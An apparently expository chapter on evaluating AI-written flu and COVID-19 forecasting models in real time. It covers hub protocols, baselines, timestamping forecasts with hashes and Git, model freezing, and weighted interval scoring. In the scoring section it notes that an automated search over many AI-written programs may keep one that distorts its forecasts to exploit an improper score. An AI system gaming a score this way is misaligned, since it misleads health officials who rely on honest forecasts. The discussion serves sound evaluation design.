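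On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 COVID-19 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Only two teams, both Polish, adjusted their forecasts for this, so the scores for the following weeks partly measured which teams had kept up with Polish news. An organiser who wants to compare models could reasonably drop the affected weeks, as long as they set a minimum backlog size for doing so, though some would consider keeping up with the news a fair part of real-time forecasting.

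#### When the classification changes

In the US hub for coronavirus variants, the definition of the outcome changes routinely. Each week, teams estimate what share of infections in each state belongs to each *clade*, a branch of the virus's family tree with a particular set of mutations. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes the hub's first season, from October 2024 to June 2025. Laboratories usually publish a virus's genetic sequence weeks after taking the sample, so teams estimate the shares for the previous 31 days as well as the next ten. The hub determines the actual shares 90 days later, when nearly all the sequences have arrived.

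By then, specialists may have reclassified some of the viruses. In April 2025 they split a new clade, 25B, from 24D, and some viruses that had counted as 24D became 25B. Suppose a team estimated on 5 March that 24D made up 10% of infections in some state, and on 3 June the hub has 100 sequences from that state. Ten are 24D under the March definitions, which matches the estimate. Under the June definitions, four of those ten are 25B, so the estimate looks far too high even though the infections haven't changed.

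MacArthur and colleagues solved this by keeping the old definitions. The hub records which version of the family tree was in force on each forecast date. Ninety days later, its software sorts all the sequences, including late arrivals, using that version. The same principle works for other outcomes whose definitions change, such as CDC's definition of a flu admission, if someone has archived the old rules and can still apply them.

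The hub also uses a program to choose each week's clades, so nobody can pick ones that suit a particular model. The program takes up to nine of the most common clades over the previous three weeks, as long as each made up at least 1% of US sequences in one of those weeks, and combines the rest as "other". The hub scores only the days for which no sequences from the state had been published by the forecast date. Otherwise a team could do well by copying the first few results instead of stating what it believed about all infections. This rule excluded 9.8% of the days, and including them did not change the overall findings.

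### What to compare the forecasts with

A baseline that is too weak makes every model look good. Over the ten weeks of the German–Polish study, the ensemble's mean WIS for German deaths one week ahead was 135, about half the baseline's 263. But deaths rose steadily for most of the period, and a forecast that continued the growth of the previous two weeks scored 134. The ensemble's apparent skill at this horizon came from predicting that deaths would keep rising. At two weeks it had a real advantage over the forecast that continued recent growth, scoring 216 against 246.

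That second baseline was not in the protocol. The organisers added it and a standard statistical forecast when they realised they needed comparisons that were simple but not completely naive. Bracher and colleagues say which comparisons they had planned and which they added, so readers can judge the departure from the protocol. Neither addition was consistently better than the original baseline, so it is useful to compare forecasts with more than one.

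The variant hub had the opposite difficulty, because repeating the last observed share would be such a poor forecast that beating it would mean little. Idaho, Maine and Nebraska each supplied one sequence in the whole first season. Where a state has three sequences on a given day, a clade's observed share can only be zero, a third, two-thirds or all of them. MacArthur and colleagues used a statistical model fitted to all US sequences as the baseline, which gives every state the same estimate. No team clearly beat it outside California. The two models from California's health department, which had faster and fuller data for their own state, beat it by only 1–2%.

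FluSight's record shows how much harder the baseline is to beat in some years than in others. The widely quoted figures for its first two seasons of hospital admission forecasts are 6 of 23 and 12 of 18 models ahead of the baseline. Those figures include the baseline and CDC's ensemble as models, but the table excludes both.

| Season | Team models with a better score than the baseline | Place of CDC's ensemble |
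|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 5 of 21 | second |
| 2022–23 | 11 of 16 | fifth |
| 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | second |

Over ten FluSight seasons, Hines and colleagues found that the ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine-learning models and models that simulate how a disease spreads when the hub was forecasting doctor visits, but not in more recent seasons. Teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast more accurately, and the association was clear in four seasons. Experience may explain this, or weaker teams may have dropped out. Either way, beating the average newcomer is weak evidence that an AI system forecasts well.

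The ensemble is the right comparator for a claim that an AI system adds something to what health officials already have. The ensemble's lead over single models is less reliable outside the United States. In the German–Polish study, the German model FIAS_FZJ-Epi1Ger had a WIS about 30% lower than the ensemble's for German cases one week ahead, but its WIS for German deaths was 65% higher.

The German hub of 2024–25 had eight models for its main indicators. Most of them beat simple benchmarks, and the ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models. In a retrospective study that served as the hub's blueprint, *Integrating Nowcasts into an Ensemble of Data-Driven Forecasting Models for SARI Hospitalizations*, an ensemble had done best on average. The two studies used different seasons and models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of real-time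 conditions. RespiCast's ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025). It did less well in some weeks, and the researchers cite a drop in the number of participating teams as one likely reason. An ensemble can become a stronger or weaker benchmark during a season, so organisers should record which models were in it each week and whether the model they are testing was one of them.

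Hubs forecast turning points badly. In the worst week of 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's 95% ranges for one week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of places, and coverage for four weeks ahead fell as low as 15%. In 2023–24, its 50% ranges for the country missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. In Germany in 2024–25, many models expected severe respiratory infections to turn down in late January, but the downturn came in mid-February. One exception in the German–Polish study was EpiExpert, an average of forecasts that people entered through a website. It did well just after changes in trend, perhaps because people knew about new restrictions before the counts reflected them.

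The main score should cover every week, with results for the turning points as a supplement. An AI system could help most in the weeks when the trend turned, but scoring only those weeks favors a forecaster who predicts a dramatic change every week, because the weeks when that forecaster was wrong are left out.

### A protocol to copy

This protocol is for a live test of one AI-written flu model in FluSight in early 2027. The dates and thresholds are examples. The developer should deposit the completed version in a public registry before the first forecast.

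1. Claim to test: the named model has a lower mean WIS than FluSight's ensemble over the whole period. Every other comparison is secondary. State here how you will calculate the uncertainty of the difference.
2. Model: name the version that will make the first forecast. Apply any change only to later forecasts, and publish its date and reason.
3. Quantity: patients admitted to hospital with laboratory-confirmed flu in each Sunday-to-Saturday week, as published by CDC.
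4. Places: the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. Score the national forecasts separately.
5. Dates and horizons: forecast on the 13 Wednesdays from 6 January to 31 March 2027, for the week of submission and the next three. The first week ends on 9 January and the last on 24 April. This makes 2,704 forecasts. Report each horizon as well as the average.
6. Truth: CDC's data file as it stands on 23 June 2027. Repeat the scoring with the file of 21 July to see whether later corrections matter.
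7. Score: mean WIS on the logarithm of the count plus one. Also report the WIS on plain counts and the coverage of the 50% and 95% ranges.
8. Missing forecasts: give each one the worst score of any FluSight entry for the same place, week and horizon. If more than a quarter are missing, report the test as incomplete.
9. Comparators: the FluSight ensemble, recalculated without this model if it is a member; the FluSight baseline; and a second baseline that continues the change between the last two weeks. Publish the code for the second baseline with the protocol.
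10. Gaps in the data: if CDC publishes no new counts, keep forecasting from the last file and report those forecasts separately. Leave out any place and week that still has no count on 23 June, for the model and the comparators alike. If that removes more than a quarter of the forecasts, report the test as incomplete.
11. Changes in the data: score each forecast under the definition in force when it was made. If that is impossible, leave out the affected weeks for every forecaster. Exclude a state for poor data only if CDC does so in its own evaluation.
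12. Departures: publish any departure from these rules with its date and reason, and give the results with and without it.
13. Publication: publish all the scores by 31 August 2027, whatever they are.

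## Submitting, timestamping and archiving forecasts

After depositing such a protocol, a developer must submit a forecast every Wednesday, in a format that outsiders can score and with a date they can trust. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the guidelines for last season's teams, describes how a hub organises this.

### One forecast through the week

In the earlier invented example, CDC releases the count of 300 admissions for the week ending 10 January on Wednesday, 14 January 2026, and the team has until 11 pm Eastern time that day to submit its forecast. It downloads the new data, runs its program and writes the results to one file. FluSight identifies each round by its *reference date*, the Saturday after the deadline, so if the team were called Lakeside and its model Tree, it would name the file 2026-01-17-Lakeside-Tree.csv.

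Each row of the file holds one quantile for one place and one week. These are five of the 23 rows for admissions in the week ending 24 January, with Alabama's location code:

| reference_date | horizon | location | target_end_date | output_type_id | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-01-17 | 1 | 01 | 2026-01-24 | 0.025 | 200 |
| 2026-01-17 | 1 | 01 | 2026-01-24 | 0.25 | 280 |
| 2026-01-17 | 1 | 01 | 2026-01-24 | 0.5 | 320 |
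| 2026-01-17 | 1 | 01 | 2026-01-24 | 0.75 | 365 |
| 2026-01-17 | 1 | 01 | 2026-01-24 | 0.975 | 500 |

Two more columns identify the values as quantiles of weekly flu admissions. A full set of forecasts for 52 places and four horizons has 4,784 rows, and the national forecast adds 92. Teams may leave out places or horizons.

The team then uploads the file to GitHub, a website that hosts code and data, as a *pull request*, a proposal to add something to a shared repository. The pull request triggers automatic checks. FluSight has used the hubverse, software from the Consortium of Infectious Disease Modeling Hubs, since the 2023–24 season. According to hubverse's *Running validation checks on a Pull Request with validate_pr()*, the software checks that the date in the file matches the date in its name, the file is in the team's own folder, no required row is missing, and the values never decrease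 from one quantile to the next. It also compares the current time with the submission window.

The standard checks cover only the form of the file. If a bug multiplied every value by ten, the median would be 3,200 and the file would still pass. Hubs can add their own checks, but a team should plot its forecast against recent counts before uploading it.

CDC's COVID-19 hub has the same deadline and format. It automatically adds a valid file to the repository if the team has registered the person uploading it. According to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, a person must review every new model and every change to a model's description.

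CDC then builds the ensemble. *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons* (Nagraj, Williams and Turner, 2023) reports that in the first two seasons of hospital forecasts, a forecast had to arrive before the deadline and come from a model its team had designated "primary", "secondary" or "proposed". In the round of 11 February 2026, 37 forecasts from 29 groups qualified for the ensemble in at least one place. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists them and gives the ensemble's range of 4,100 to 24,000 admissions nationwide for the week ending 28 February.

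Entries differ in the places they cover. CDC's national chart for that round shows 33 of the 37 models. Google's entry, Google_SAI-FluEns, is missing from it but appears on the charts for Alabama and other states. Anyone who quotes a model's record should look up which forecasts it made in the public repository.

### Which date to trust

The reference date in the file is only a label. The team typed it, and it falls three days after the deadline.

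GitHub stores files with Git, a program that saves successive versions of a project. Each saved version is a *commit*, which Git dates using the clock on the submitter's computer. The submitter can reset that clock or give Git a different date. In July 2026, a developer could upload a forecast with a median of 410 in a commit dated 14 January, and GitHub's list of commits would show the January date. A digital signature would not expose this, because it confirms who made a commit but does not reliably establish when.

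GitHub records when a pull request opens and when its checks run, and the submitter cannot alter those times. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* gives clear audit trails as one reason for storing forecasts as files under version control. That reason holds for a hub, where every file arrives through a pull request, but it is weaker for a team that uploads forecasts to its own repository, because the dates readers see first there come from the team's computer. Readers would have to find the upload time separately, for instance in GH Archive, an independent project that records public activity on GitHub. GH Archive would have no record of uploads made while the repository was private.

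By default, GitHub also deletes the logs of automatic checks after 90 days, so the log for 14 January would be gone by mid-April. The pull request remains, along with its opening time.

Git is better at showing that nobody has rewritten the record since. It computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents and the previous commit's identifier. If someone altered January's commit in July, every later identifier would change, and anyone who had copied the repository in the spring would see the mismatch. In a hub with dozens of teams, many people have such copies. The hubverse also keeps a copy of FluSight's files on Amazon's cloud servers, but it updates in real time, so it protects mainly against losing the repository. To detect edits, someone has to keep old copies that aren't overwritten by later versions.

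### Dating a forecast without a hub

Many forecasters have no hub to submit to, and some don't want to reveal a forecast before the outcome. They can publish a *hash* of the file instead. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. The most common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash.

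Suppose a forecaster expects 42 flu admissions in a small state and saves a file containing only the characters 42. The file's SHA-256 hash begins 73475cb4. If the file contained 43 instead, the hash would begin 44cb730c.

1. On 14 January the forecaster sends the first hash to a timestamping service. The service returns a signed receipt for that hash with the time, 8:15 pm, without ever seeing the forecast.
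2. The forecaster posts the hash in public, so that others know a sealed forecast exists.
3. On 28 January, when the count comes out, the forecaster publishes the file and the receipt. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare the two.

If the count is 43 and the forecaster quietly edits the file to match, its hash will no longer agree with the receipt.

In this example, anyone who sees the hash on 14 January can hash every whole number up to 1,000 in less than a second and find that 42 matches. The forecaster should therefore add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, and reveal the string with the forecast. A hub file with thousands of values is too varied to guess, but a language model often answers a yes-or-no question with a whole-number percentage, which has only about a hundred possible values.

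The hash also depends on every character in the file. If someone opens the hub file in a spreadsheet program and saves it again, the program may change location code 01 to 1, and the hash will no longer match even though the forecast is the same. The forecaster should keep the original file unchanged and work on copies.

Timestamping services differ in whom the reader has to trust. A timestamping authority signs each receipt with its own key, so the reader relies on its honesty and its clock. OpenTimestamps, a free service, combines many hashes into one and records the result in the Bitcoin ledger, which thousands of computers copy. No single organisation could backdate an entry, but the date is accurate only to within a few hours. That is usually close enough for a weekly forecast, and forecasters can use both services at almost no cost.

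### What a timestamp leaves open

A receipt shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not whether the forecaster also timestamped alternative forecasts and later hid them. To guard against this, the forecaster can publish a list of every model before the first forecast, with each model's name, the places it covers and its schedule. The forecaster then posts one hash per listed model every week, so readers can see if a file never appears. The forecaster could still keep a second list under another name, although this is harder at a hub whose staff review each new model.

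A timestamp also doesn't show who wrote the numbers. Suppose Lakeside's program produces a median of 320, and an epidemiologist on the team, who has read about crowded emergency rooms, changes it to 380 before uploading the file. The edited forecast may well be better, but its score measures the combined work of the program and the epidemiologist. The team should save the program's unedited output with its own hash, and log who changed which values, when and why. Scoring both files at the end of the season would show whether the edits helped.

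A person can also influence a forecast without typing a number, by running the program several times and submitting the output that looks most plausible, so the log should include every run. The cleanest arrangement is a scheduled job on a hosted computer that fetches the data, runs the program and uploads the file without human intervention, because the job's log documents each step. The team still needs to monitor the job, since it can keep submitting forecasts after the program has broken.

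With an AI-written model, outsiders can check the log by running the program again. They need the code, the versions of the software it depends on, the starting value for any random numbers, and that Wednesday's data file. Preserving the data takes little work, as the US variant hub shows. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the hub's software writes a small file early each Monday that links to the exact set of genetic sequences and the clade definitions for that week's round, so anyone can later reconstruct the data the teams had.

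A language-model forecaster is harder to rerun, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt and the company that hosts it may retire it before the season ends. The saved record then has to replace a rerun, so it should include the dated version of the model, its settings, the full prompt, each search with its time and the text of the pages it returned, and every answer. If the forecaster averages eight answers, as xAI's entry on ForecastBench did, the log should include all eight. Readers can also check the log for market prices in the search results, which could explain a good score. A hash of the weights file identifies the version of a model with public weights, but for a commercial model readers have to trust the company's version name.

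Finally, dated files do not show that the same model made every forecast. Hubs collect a description of each model but do not reliably record changes during a season. The hubverse documentation page *Model metadata* advises hubs to use the description for facts that are likely to stay the same and to put the rest in separate notes for each round, but *Structure of hub repositories* lists those notes as optional. Nagraj and colleagues, who compared 11 forecasters across two flu seasons, looked for changes of method in the history of the descriptions. This could reveal only the changes that teams had written down.

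A team can show whether its code has changed between forecasts by publishing a hash of the code with each one. The hash stays the same until the code changes, so a new hash marks the week of a change. The team can keep the code private, but its change log should give the reason for each change.

### Freezing the model or updating it

The team must also decide whether to allow changes at all. InfluPaint, the University of North Carolina's flu model, which treats a season as an image and fills in the missing weeks, entered FluSight under one name for three seasons while its developers kept rebuilding it. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) report in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* that it placed 24th of 27 models on mean WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25.

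The live record therefore covers a model that improved, but it doesn't show how the latest version would have done in earlier winters. The developers tested this retrospectively, and the version in their paper beat FluSight's ensemble by 6% in 2023–24 and by 19% in 2024–25. They gave it final counts up to each forecast date, which they say biases the comparison. The live and retrospective results for 2023–24 could differ because the model improved, because the data were revised, or because the developers made choices after seeing that winter. Lemaitre and Lessler say the difficulty of judging the final version in real time over several seasons is a limitation of their study and of other forecasting studies.

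"Frozen" can mean several things for an AI-written model, and each arrangement tests something different.

| What stays fixed all season | What may change | What the season's score measures |
|---|---|---|
| The program and its fitted parameters | The counts it reads each week | One finished forecasting tool |
| The program | Its parameters, which it refits to new counts by a fixed rule | A program in routine use |
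| The AI system, its instructions and a schedule | The program, which the system rewrites on that schedule | The AI system's ability to write forecasting programs |
| Nothing | Anything the team chooses | The team together with its tools |

Aygün and colleagues used the arrangement in the third row, but with stored data: they had ERA search for a new program in each period of the COVID-19 season. A live test of the claim that an AI system can write expert-level forecasting software should use the same arrangement. If people choose when to search again, or which of the new programs to submit, the score partly measures their judgement.

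Freezing a forecasting program makes its score easy to interpret but can make the test unrealistic. A health department that relied on a model would expect someone to repair it when hospitals changed how they report. A frozen program may also fail for trivial reasons, such as CDC renaming a column in its data file. The rules can allow repairs that only get the program running again, as long as the team publishes each one, and forbid changes to how it forecasts.

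Updating a model mid-season gives the new version a shorter record. Last season had 27 weekly deadlines. If Lakeside had switched to a new version on 4 February, that version would have made only 16 forecasts, all after the late-December peak. A good average over those weeks would be weak evidence of how well the version forecasts a steep rise.

The most informative design is to freeze one copy of the model in November, update another freely, and submit or timestamp the forecasts of both. If the frozen copy has a mean WIS of 30 from February to May and the updated one 27, the updates improved the score by 10%, at least for that spring. Without the frozen copy, the team could not tell whether a better score came from the updates or from an easier stretch of the season. Both copies belong on the list of entries, with one named in advance as the model under test.

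### Late, corrected and withdrawn forecasts

A forecast that misses the deadline may still be prospective. If Lakeside's file had arrived on Saturday 17 January, nobody would have known the count for the week ending 24 January, but the team would have had Friday's fuller data, which the other teams lacked on Wednesday. A late file fails the hubverse check, and organisers should normally treat it as missing. If they accept one, for example after a fault in the hub's system, they should mark it and report the results with and without it.

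Submission deadlines sometimes move, so the archive needs the actual upload time of each file, which cannot be inferred from the reference date. Over Christmas 2025, CDC's COVID-19 hub set the deadline for reference date 27 December at Monday 29 December, when it expected the delayed data. For reference date 3 January, it expected the data on Wednesday 31 December, as usual, but let teams submit until Sunday 4 January. Both deadlines fell after the end of the week that the "current week" forecast covered, though CDC had not yet published that week's count. At New Year, teams that submitted on the Sunday also had four more days of news than teams that submitted on the Wednesday.

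Teams can correct forecasts without harm until the submission deadline. By default, the hubverse software lets them replace a file until then, and Git keeps the earlier version. After the deadline, the software flags any change, deletion or renaming as an error and names the file. In a hubverse test repository, someone has altered the baseline's file for one week and deleted another model's file and description, and the check fails on all three.

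Maintainers can still accept a flagged file, and they can relax or switch off these checks. The settings are files in the repository, so readers can see whether anyone changed them during the season.

Suppose that on Thursday Lakeside notices that it submitted 3,200 instead of 320. It is better to score the file that was in the repository at the deadline, even if that seems petty for such an obvious mistake, and to store the corrected file beside it with a note. Teams look hardest for mistakes in forecasts that turned out badly, and they may never find an error that happened to bring a forecast closer to the count. If organisers accept corrections after the deadline, scores will drift in the teams' favour. CDC can still leave an obviously broken forecast out of the ensemble, because the ensemble is meant to inform hospitals and the public.

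A team may stop submitting at any time, but the forecasts it has already made should stay in the archive and in the scores. If a team could remove its forecasts after a bad season, its record would contain only the seasons that went well. Git normally keeps a deleted file in the repository's history, where anyone can recover it.

A public repository can also close. The first US COVID-19 hub stopped taking forecasts in May 2024 but kept its files online as a historical record. The hubverse maintains an archive of FluSight's forecasts from 2015 to 2020, with 29 million rows from 99 models. Organisers of smaller tests should not count on others to preserve their files. At the end of the season, they can deposit the forecasts, each Wednesday's data file, the code and the logs with a service that gives each deposit a permanent identifier.

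## Scoring the forecasts

When a season ends, the archive holds 23 quantiles for each place and week, and CDC's data file holds one count to compare them with. Most epidemic forecasters score each comparison with the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from traces of virus in wastewater, calls the "de facto standard". The way an analyst averages the scores can affect which model ranks first.

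### The weighted interval score

The WIS builds on the *interval score*, which grades a single range. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, trace the idea to statistical papers of 1968 and 1972. The formula is:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and α is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside it, which is 0.5 for a 50% range and 0.05 for a 95% range. The distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the range is d, which is zero if the outcome is inside. Forecasters are always penalized for the width of a range, and penalized further when the outcome falls outside it. Each admission outside the range adds 4 points for a 50% range and 40 for a 95% range. The penalty is larger for a 95% range because outcomes should rarely fall outside it.

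The WIS combines the interval scores of K ranges with the error of the median, m, for an outcome y:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all ranges of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

Before the final division, each admission by which the actual count falls outside any range adds one point, because the weight α/2 cancels the multiplier 2/α. Each admission in a range's width adds 0.25 points for a 50% range and 0.025 for a 95% range.

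Suppose two forecasters predict admissions in the same state and week, each with a median and two ranges, and the count is 140.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 110 |
| 50% range | 80–125 | 85–145 |
| 95% range | 50–180 | 45–230 |
| Half the median's error | 20 | 15 |
| 50% range: width × 0.25 | 11.25 | 15 |
| 50% range: distance to the outcome | 15 | 0 |
| 95% range: width × 0.025 | 3.25 | 4.625 |
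| 95% range: distance to the outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 49.5 | 34.625 |
| WIS (total ÷ 2.5) | 19.8 | 13.85 |

B's WIS is 30% better than A's, although its ranges are wider. Analysts often split the WIS into a part for width and parts for predicting too little or too much. Width accounts for 5.8 of A's 19.8 points and 7.85 of B's 13.85. The rest comes from predicting too few admissions, which adds 14 points for A and 6 for B.

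If hospitals later correct the count to 110, A scores 7.8 and B 7.85, and B's lead disappears. So a protocol has to specify in advance which data file will be used for scoring.

When a forecast is a single number, its WIS equals its absolute error, so a WIS of 13.85 is as bad as a single-number forecast that misses by about 14 admissions. With many ranges, the WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a complete probability distribution and the outcome. Bracher and colleagues scored 26 FluSight models from 2016–17 both ways, and the two scores agreed almost perfectly.

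Hub files list quantiles rather than ranges, and a program can score each quantile directly. A quantile at level τ scores 2τ points for each admission the outcome is above it, or 2(1 − τ) points for each admission the outcome is below it. The WIS is the average of these scores. A's five quantiles score 4.5, 30, 40, 22.5 and 2 points, which again average 19.8.

Published formulas differ, so a worked example like this one is useful for checking code. An early version of Bracher and colleagues' paper used a formula that would give A a score of 23.2, and they changed it because it did not exactly match the quantile version. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that gives 33. For a given number of ranges, that formula inflates every score by the same factor, about 1.9 for a hub's eleven, so it doesn't affect the ratio between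 two models. But a WIS from that formula isn't comparable with a WIS from a hub.

### Why honest ranges score best

A score is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The WIS is proper. Before the final division, raising the top of a 95% range by one admission adds 0.025 points, but saves one point if the outcome is above the range. This is worthwhile if the forecaster thinks the chance of an outcome above the range is more than 2.5%. The best top for the range is therefore the value where that chance is exactly 2.5%, which is the 97.5% quantile that the hub asks for. The same reasoning applies to every other quantile.

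Some familiar measures lack this property. Percentage error, for example, divides each miss by the outcome, which favors low forecasts. Someone who thinks 50 and 200 admissions are equally likely can expect an average percentage error of 38% by forecasting 50, but 150% by forecasting 200. Both forecasts have an expected error of 75 admissions.

Two proper scores can still rank the same forecasts differently. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Bracher and colleagues compare a wide forecast F, centred on about 60, with a narrower forecast G, centred on about 80. The outcome is 190, far above both. F has the better logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its long tail put slightly more probability on 190. G has the better WIS (88.9 against 105.3) because its quantiles were closer to 190. These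 WIS values come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced incorrect values in the original paper.

The researchers argue that G was more useful to a hospital because a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with G and 118 with F. They add that the logarithmic score may be better where a single badly wrong forecast would do great harm, because it penalizes such forecasts much more.

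Proper scores reward honesty in forecasters who want the best average score, but one who cares only about finishing first in a ranking may still do better by gambling, like the election forecaster whom Paleka and colleagues describe.

### The dispute over FluSight's old score

In FluSight's forecasts of visits to doctors, teams gave a probability to each possible outcome, such as each week in which the season might peak. Until the 2018–19 season, CDC graded these forecasts with the *multibin logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the total probability a team gave to the correct answer and its neighbours. The neighbours were the weeks just before and after for the timing of the peak, and all values within half a percentage point for the percentage of visits. In an example from *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017), a team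 assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to weeks 19, 20 and 21, and the peak comes in week 20. The score is the natural logarithm of 0.6, or −0.51. A perfect score was 0, and late submissions got −10.

The score allowed this tolerance because health officials can prepare equally well whether the peak comes in week 20 or week 21, and because the tolerance made the score less sensitive to later corrections of the data. Its supporters said it measured "accuracy of practical significance".

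Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, showed how a forecaster could exploit the tolerance. If a forecaster believes that the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5, reporting that belief gives an expected score of −0.27. Claiming certainty about week 4 gives a perfect 0 in all three cases, because weeks 3 and 5 fall within the tolerance.

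Forecasters can sometimes maximize their expected score by misstating which outcome is most likely, not just by overstating their confidence. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster believes week 4 has a probability of one third and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 have one sixth each. The highest expected score comes from submitting 50% for week 3, 50% for week 5 and nothing for week 4.

Bracher then applied the strategy to the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016–17. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven quantities that FluSight graded. For visits one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, which is like raising the typical probability given to the right answer from 74% to 83%. But the altered forecasts had spikes and gaps that would have made them useless to a health department.

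Nicholas Reich and colleagues, including CDC staff and FluSight forecasters, replied in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. An earlier paper by many of the same people had already acknowledged that the score was not proper. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether making the score easy for officials to interpret justified that flaw. Bracher suggested using a proper score for the ranking and reporting more intuitive measures beside it, which seems better because officials would still have numbers they can easily interpret.

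There is no sign that any team cheated, and Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had done so deliberately. The flaw probably made little difference to the rankings. Across the 26 models of 2016–17, the multibin score agreed closely with the WIS, and the same three models ranked highest under every score that Bracher and colleagues tried.

But Bracher also warned that forecasters could distort their forecasts without knowing it, because many automatically tune their models to the organisers' score. AI-written models are more exposed to this, because a search that keeps the best of 2,000 programs is likely to keep one that distorts its forecasts if distortion improves the score.

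The ordinary logarithmic score, without neighbours, is proper, but a floor such as FluSight's −10 makes it improper again, because a team scores no worse for calling an unlikely outcome impossible. The logarithmic score also cannot grade forecasts that consist only of quantiles, because they don't show how much probability the forecaster gave to an outcome outside the widest range. Even a perfect forecaster giving 98% ranges for some 50 states would see such an outcome about once a week. The US COVID-19 hub asked for quantiles in 2020 because case and death counts varied too widely for a fixed list of possible outcomes, so it needed a score like the WIS. Because the logarithmic score cannot grade quantiles, Hines and colleagues had to use it for FluSight's seasons of doctor visits and the WIS for its seasons of hospital admissions.

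### Relative to what?

The WIS depends on how much flu there is. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the mean WIS of CDC's ensemble was 13.86 in the first season and 51.72 in the second. The second season had far more admissions, and the baseline's WIS also rose, from 16.99 to 67.69, so the increase does not mean that the ensemble became almost four times worse.

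*Relative WIS* removes most of this effect by dividing a model's WIS by that of a reference forecast for the same places and weeks. Against the baseline, which repeats the last count, the ensemble's relative WIS was 0.82 in 2021–22 and 0.77 in 2022–23, an improvement of 18% and then 23%.

CDC calculates relative WIS against its baseline, while studies of AI systems often calculate it against the hub's ensemble. In 2022–23, the model UMass-trends_ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.80 in CDC's table, which is 20% better than the baseline. Its WIS of 53.86 was 4% worse than that of CDC's ensemble. Aygün and colleagues' 0.89 for ERA's programs was relative to the COVID-19 hub's ensemble. A reader who compared the 0.89 directly with UMass's 0.80 would wrongly conclude that it was the worse score.

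Dividing a model's relative WIS by the ensemble's converts it from one reference to the other. For the UMass model, this gives 0.80 ÷ 0.77 = 1.04. The conversion works only if all the figures come from the same test.

Other studies compare forecasts with different references. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends recent patterns in a series. Gibson and colleagues developed an adjustment that lowers forecasts as an epidemic runs out of people to infect. It reduced the errors of three simple flu models by an average of 19.5% and improved archived forecasts from the COVID-19 hub's ensemble by 5.2%. Because the 19.5% reduction is relative to the same flu models without the adjustment, it does not show whether the adjusted models would have beaten the forecasts a health department already receives.

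A season's average also hides differences between states. In 2022–23, the relative WIS of individual models ranged from 0.32 to 12.35 across states. The ensemble's ranged only from 0.63 to 1.00, so it was no worse than the baseline in any state, which is a large part of its appeal to officials.

### When models miss different weeks

Average scores are misleading when one model skips the difficult forecasts, as the University of North Carolina's model did in 2022–23. Suppose a season has two quiet weeks and two steep ones. Model C forecasts all four, and model D forecasts only the quiet ones.

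| | Mean WIS, quiet weeks | Mean WIS, steep weeks | Mean WIS of submitted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Model C | 16 | 54 | 35 |
| Model D | 18 | none | 18 |

D's average is about half of C's, but C was better in both of the weeks that they both forecast. Hubs often deal with this by *pairwise comparison*, which Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, describe. It works as follows:

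1. For each pair of models, take only the forecasts that both made and divide one mean WIS by the other. C against the baseline is 35 ÷ 40, or 0.875. D against the baseline is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90, and D against C is 18 ÷ 16, or 1.125.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios, including a ratio of 1 with itself. With three models, this means multiplying the three ratios and taking the cube root. The result is 0.92 for C, 1.00 for D and 1.08 for the baseline.
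3. Divide each result by the baseline's. C's relative WIS is 0.85 and D's is 0.93.

C now ranks first, as it should, but the method has weaknesses. C's direct ratio to the baseline was 0.875, but its relative WIS is 0.85 because it also beat D. A model's score can therefore change if an organiser adds or removes another model. The method also doesn't show how D would have done in the steep weeks. A team would still gain by submitting only when its model had an advantage over the others, so hubs also need to require each team to submit a minimum share of the forecasts.

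For 2023–24, CDC described a slightly different calculation, which compares the geometric mean of a model's WIS with that of the corresponding baseline forecasts. If the geometric mean covers individual forecasts, this amounts to averaging the logarithms of their scores. Bosse and colleagues warn against taking logarithms after scoring. When they did so in a simulation, a forecast whose spread was about 10% too narrow had the best expected score. The effect on CDC's rankings may be small, but an organiser can avoid the problem by averaging ordinary scores first and dividing afterwards. Strictly speaking, dividing by a baseline's average also makes a score improper, though Bosse and colleagues note that forecasters widely accept this.

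### Counts or logarithms

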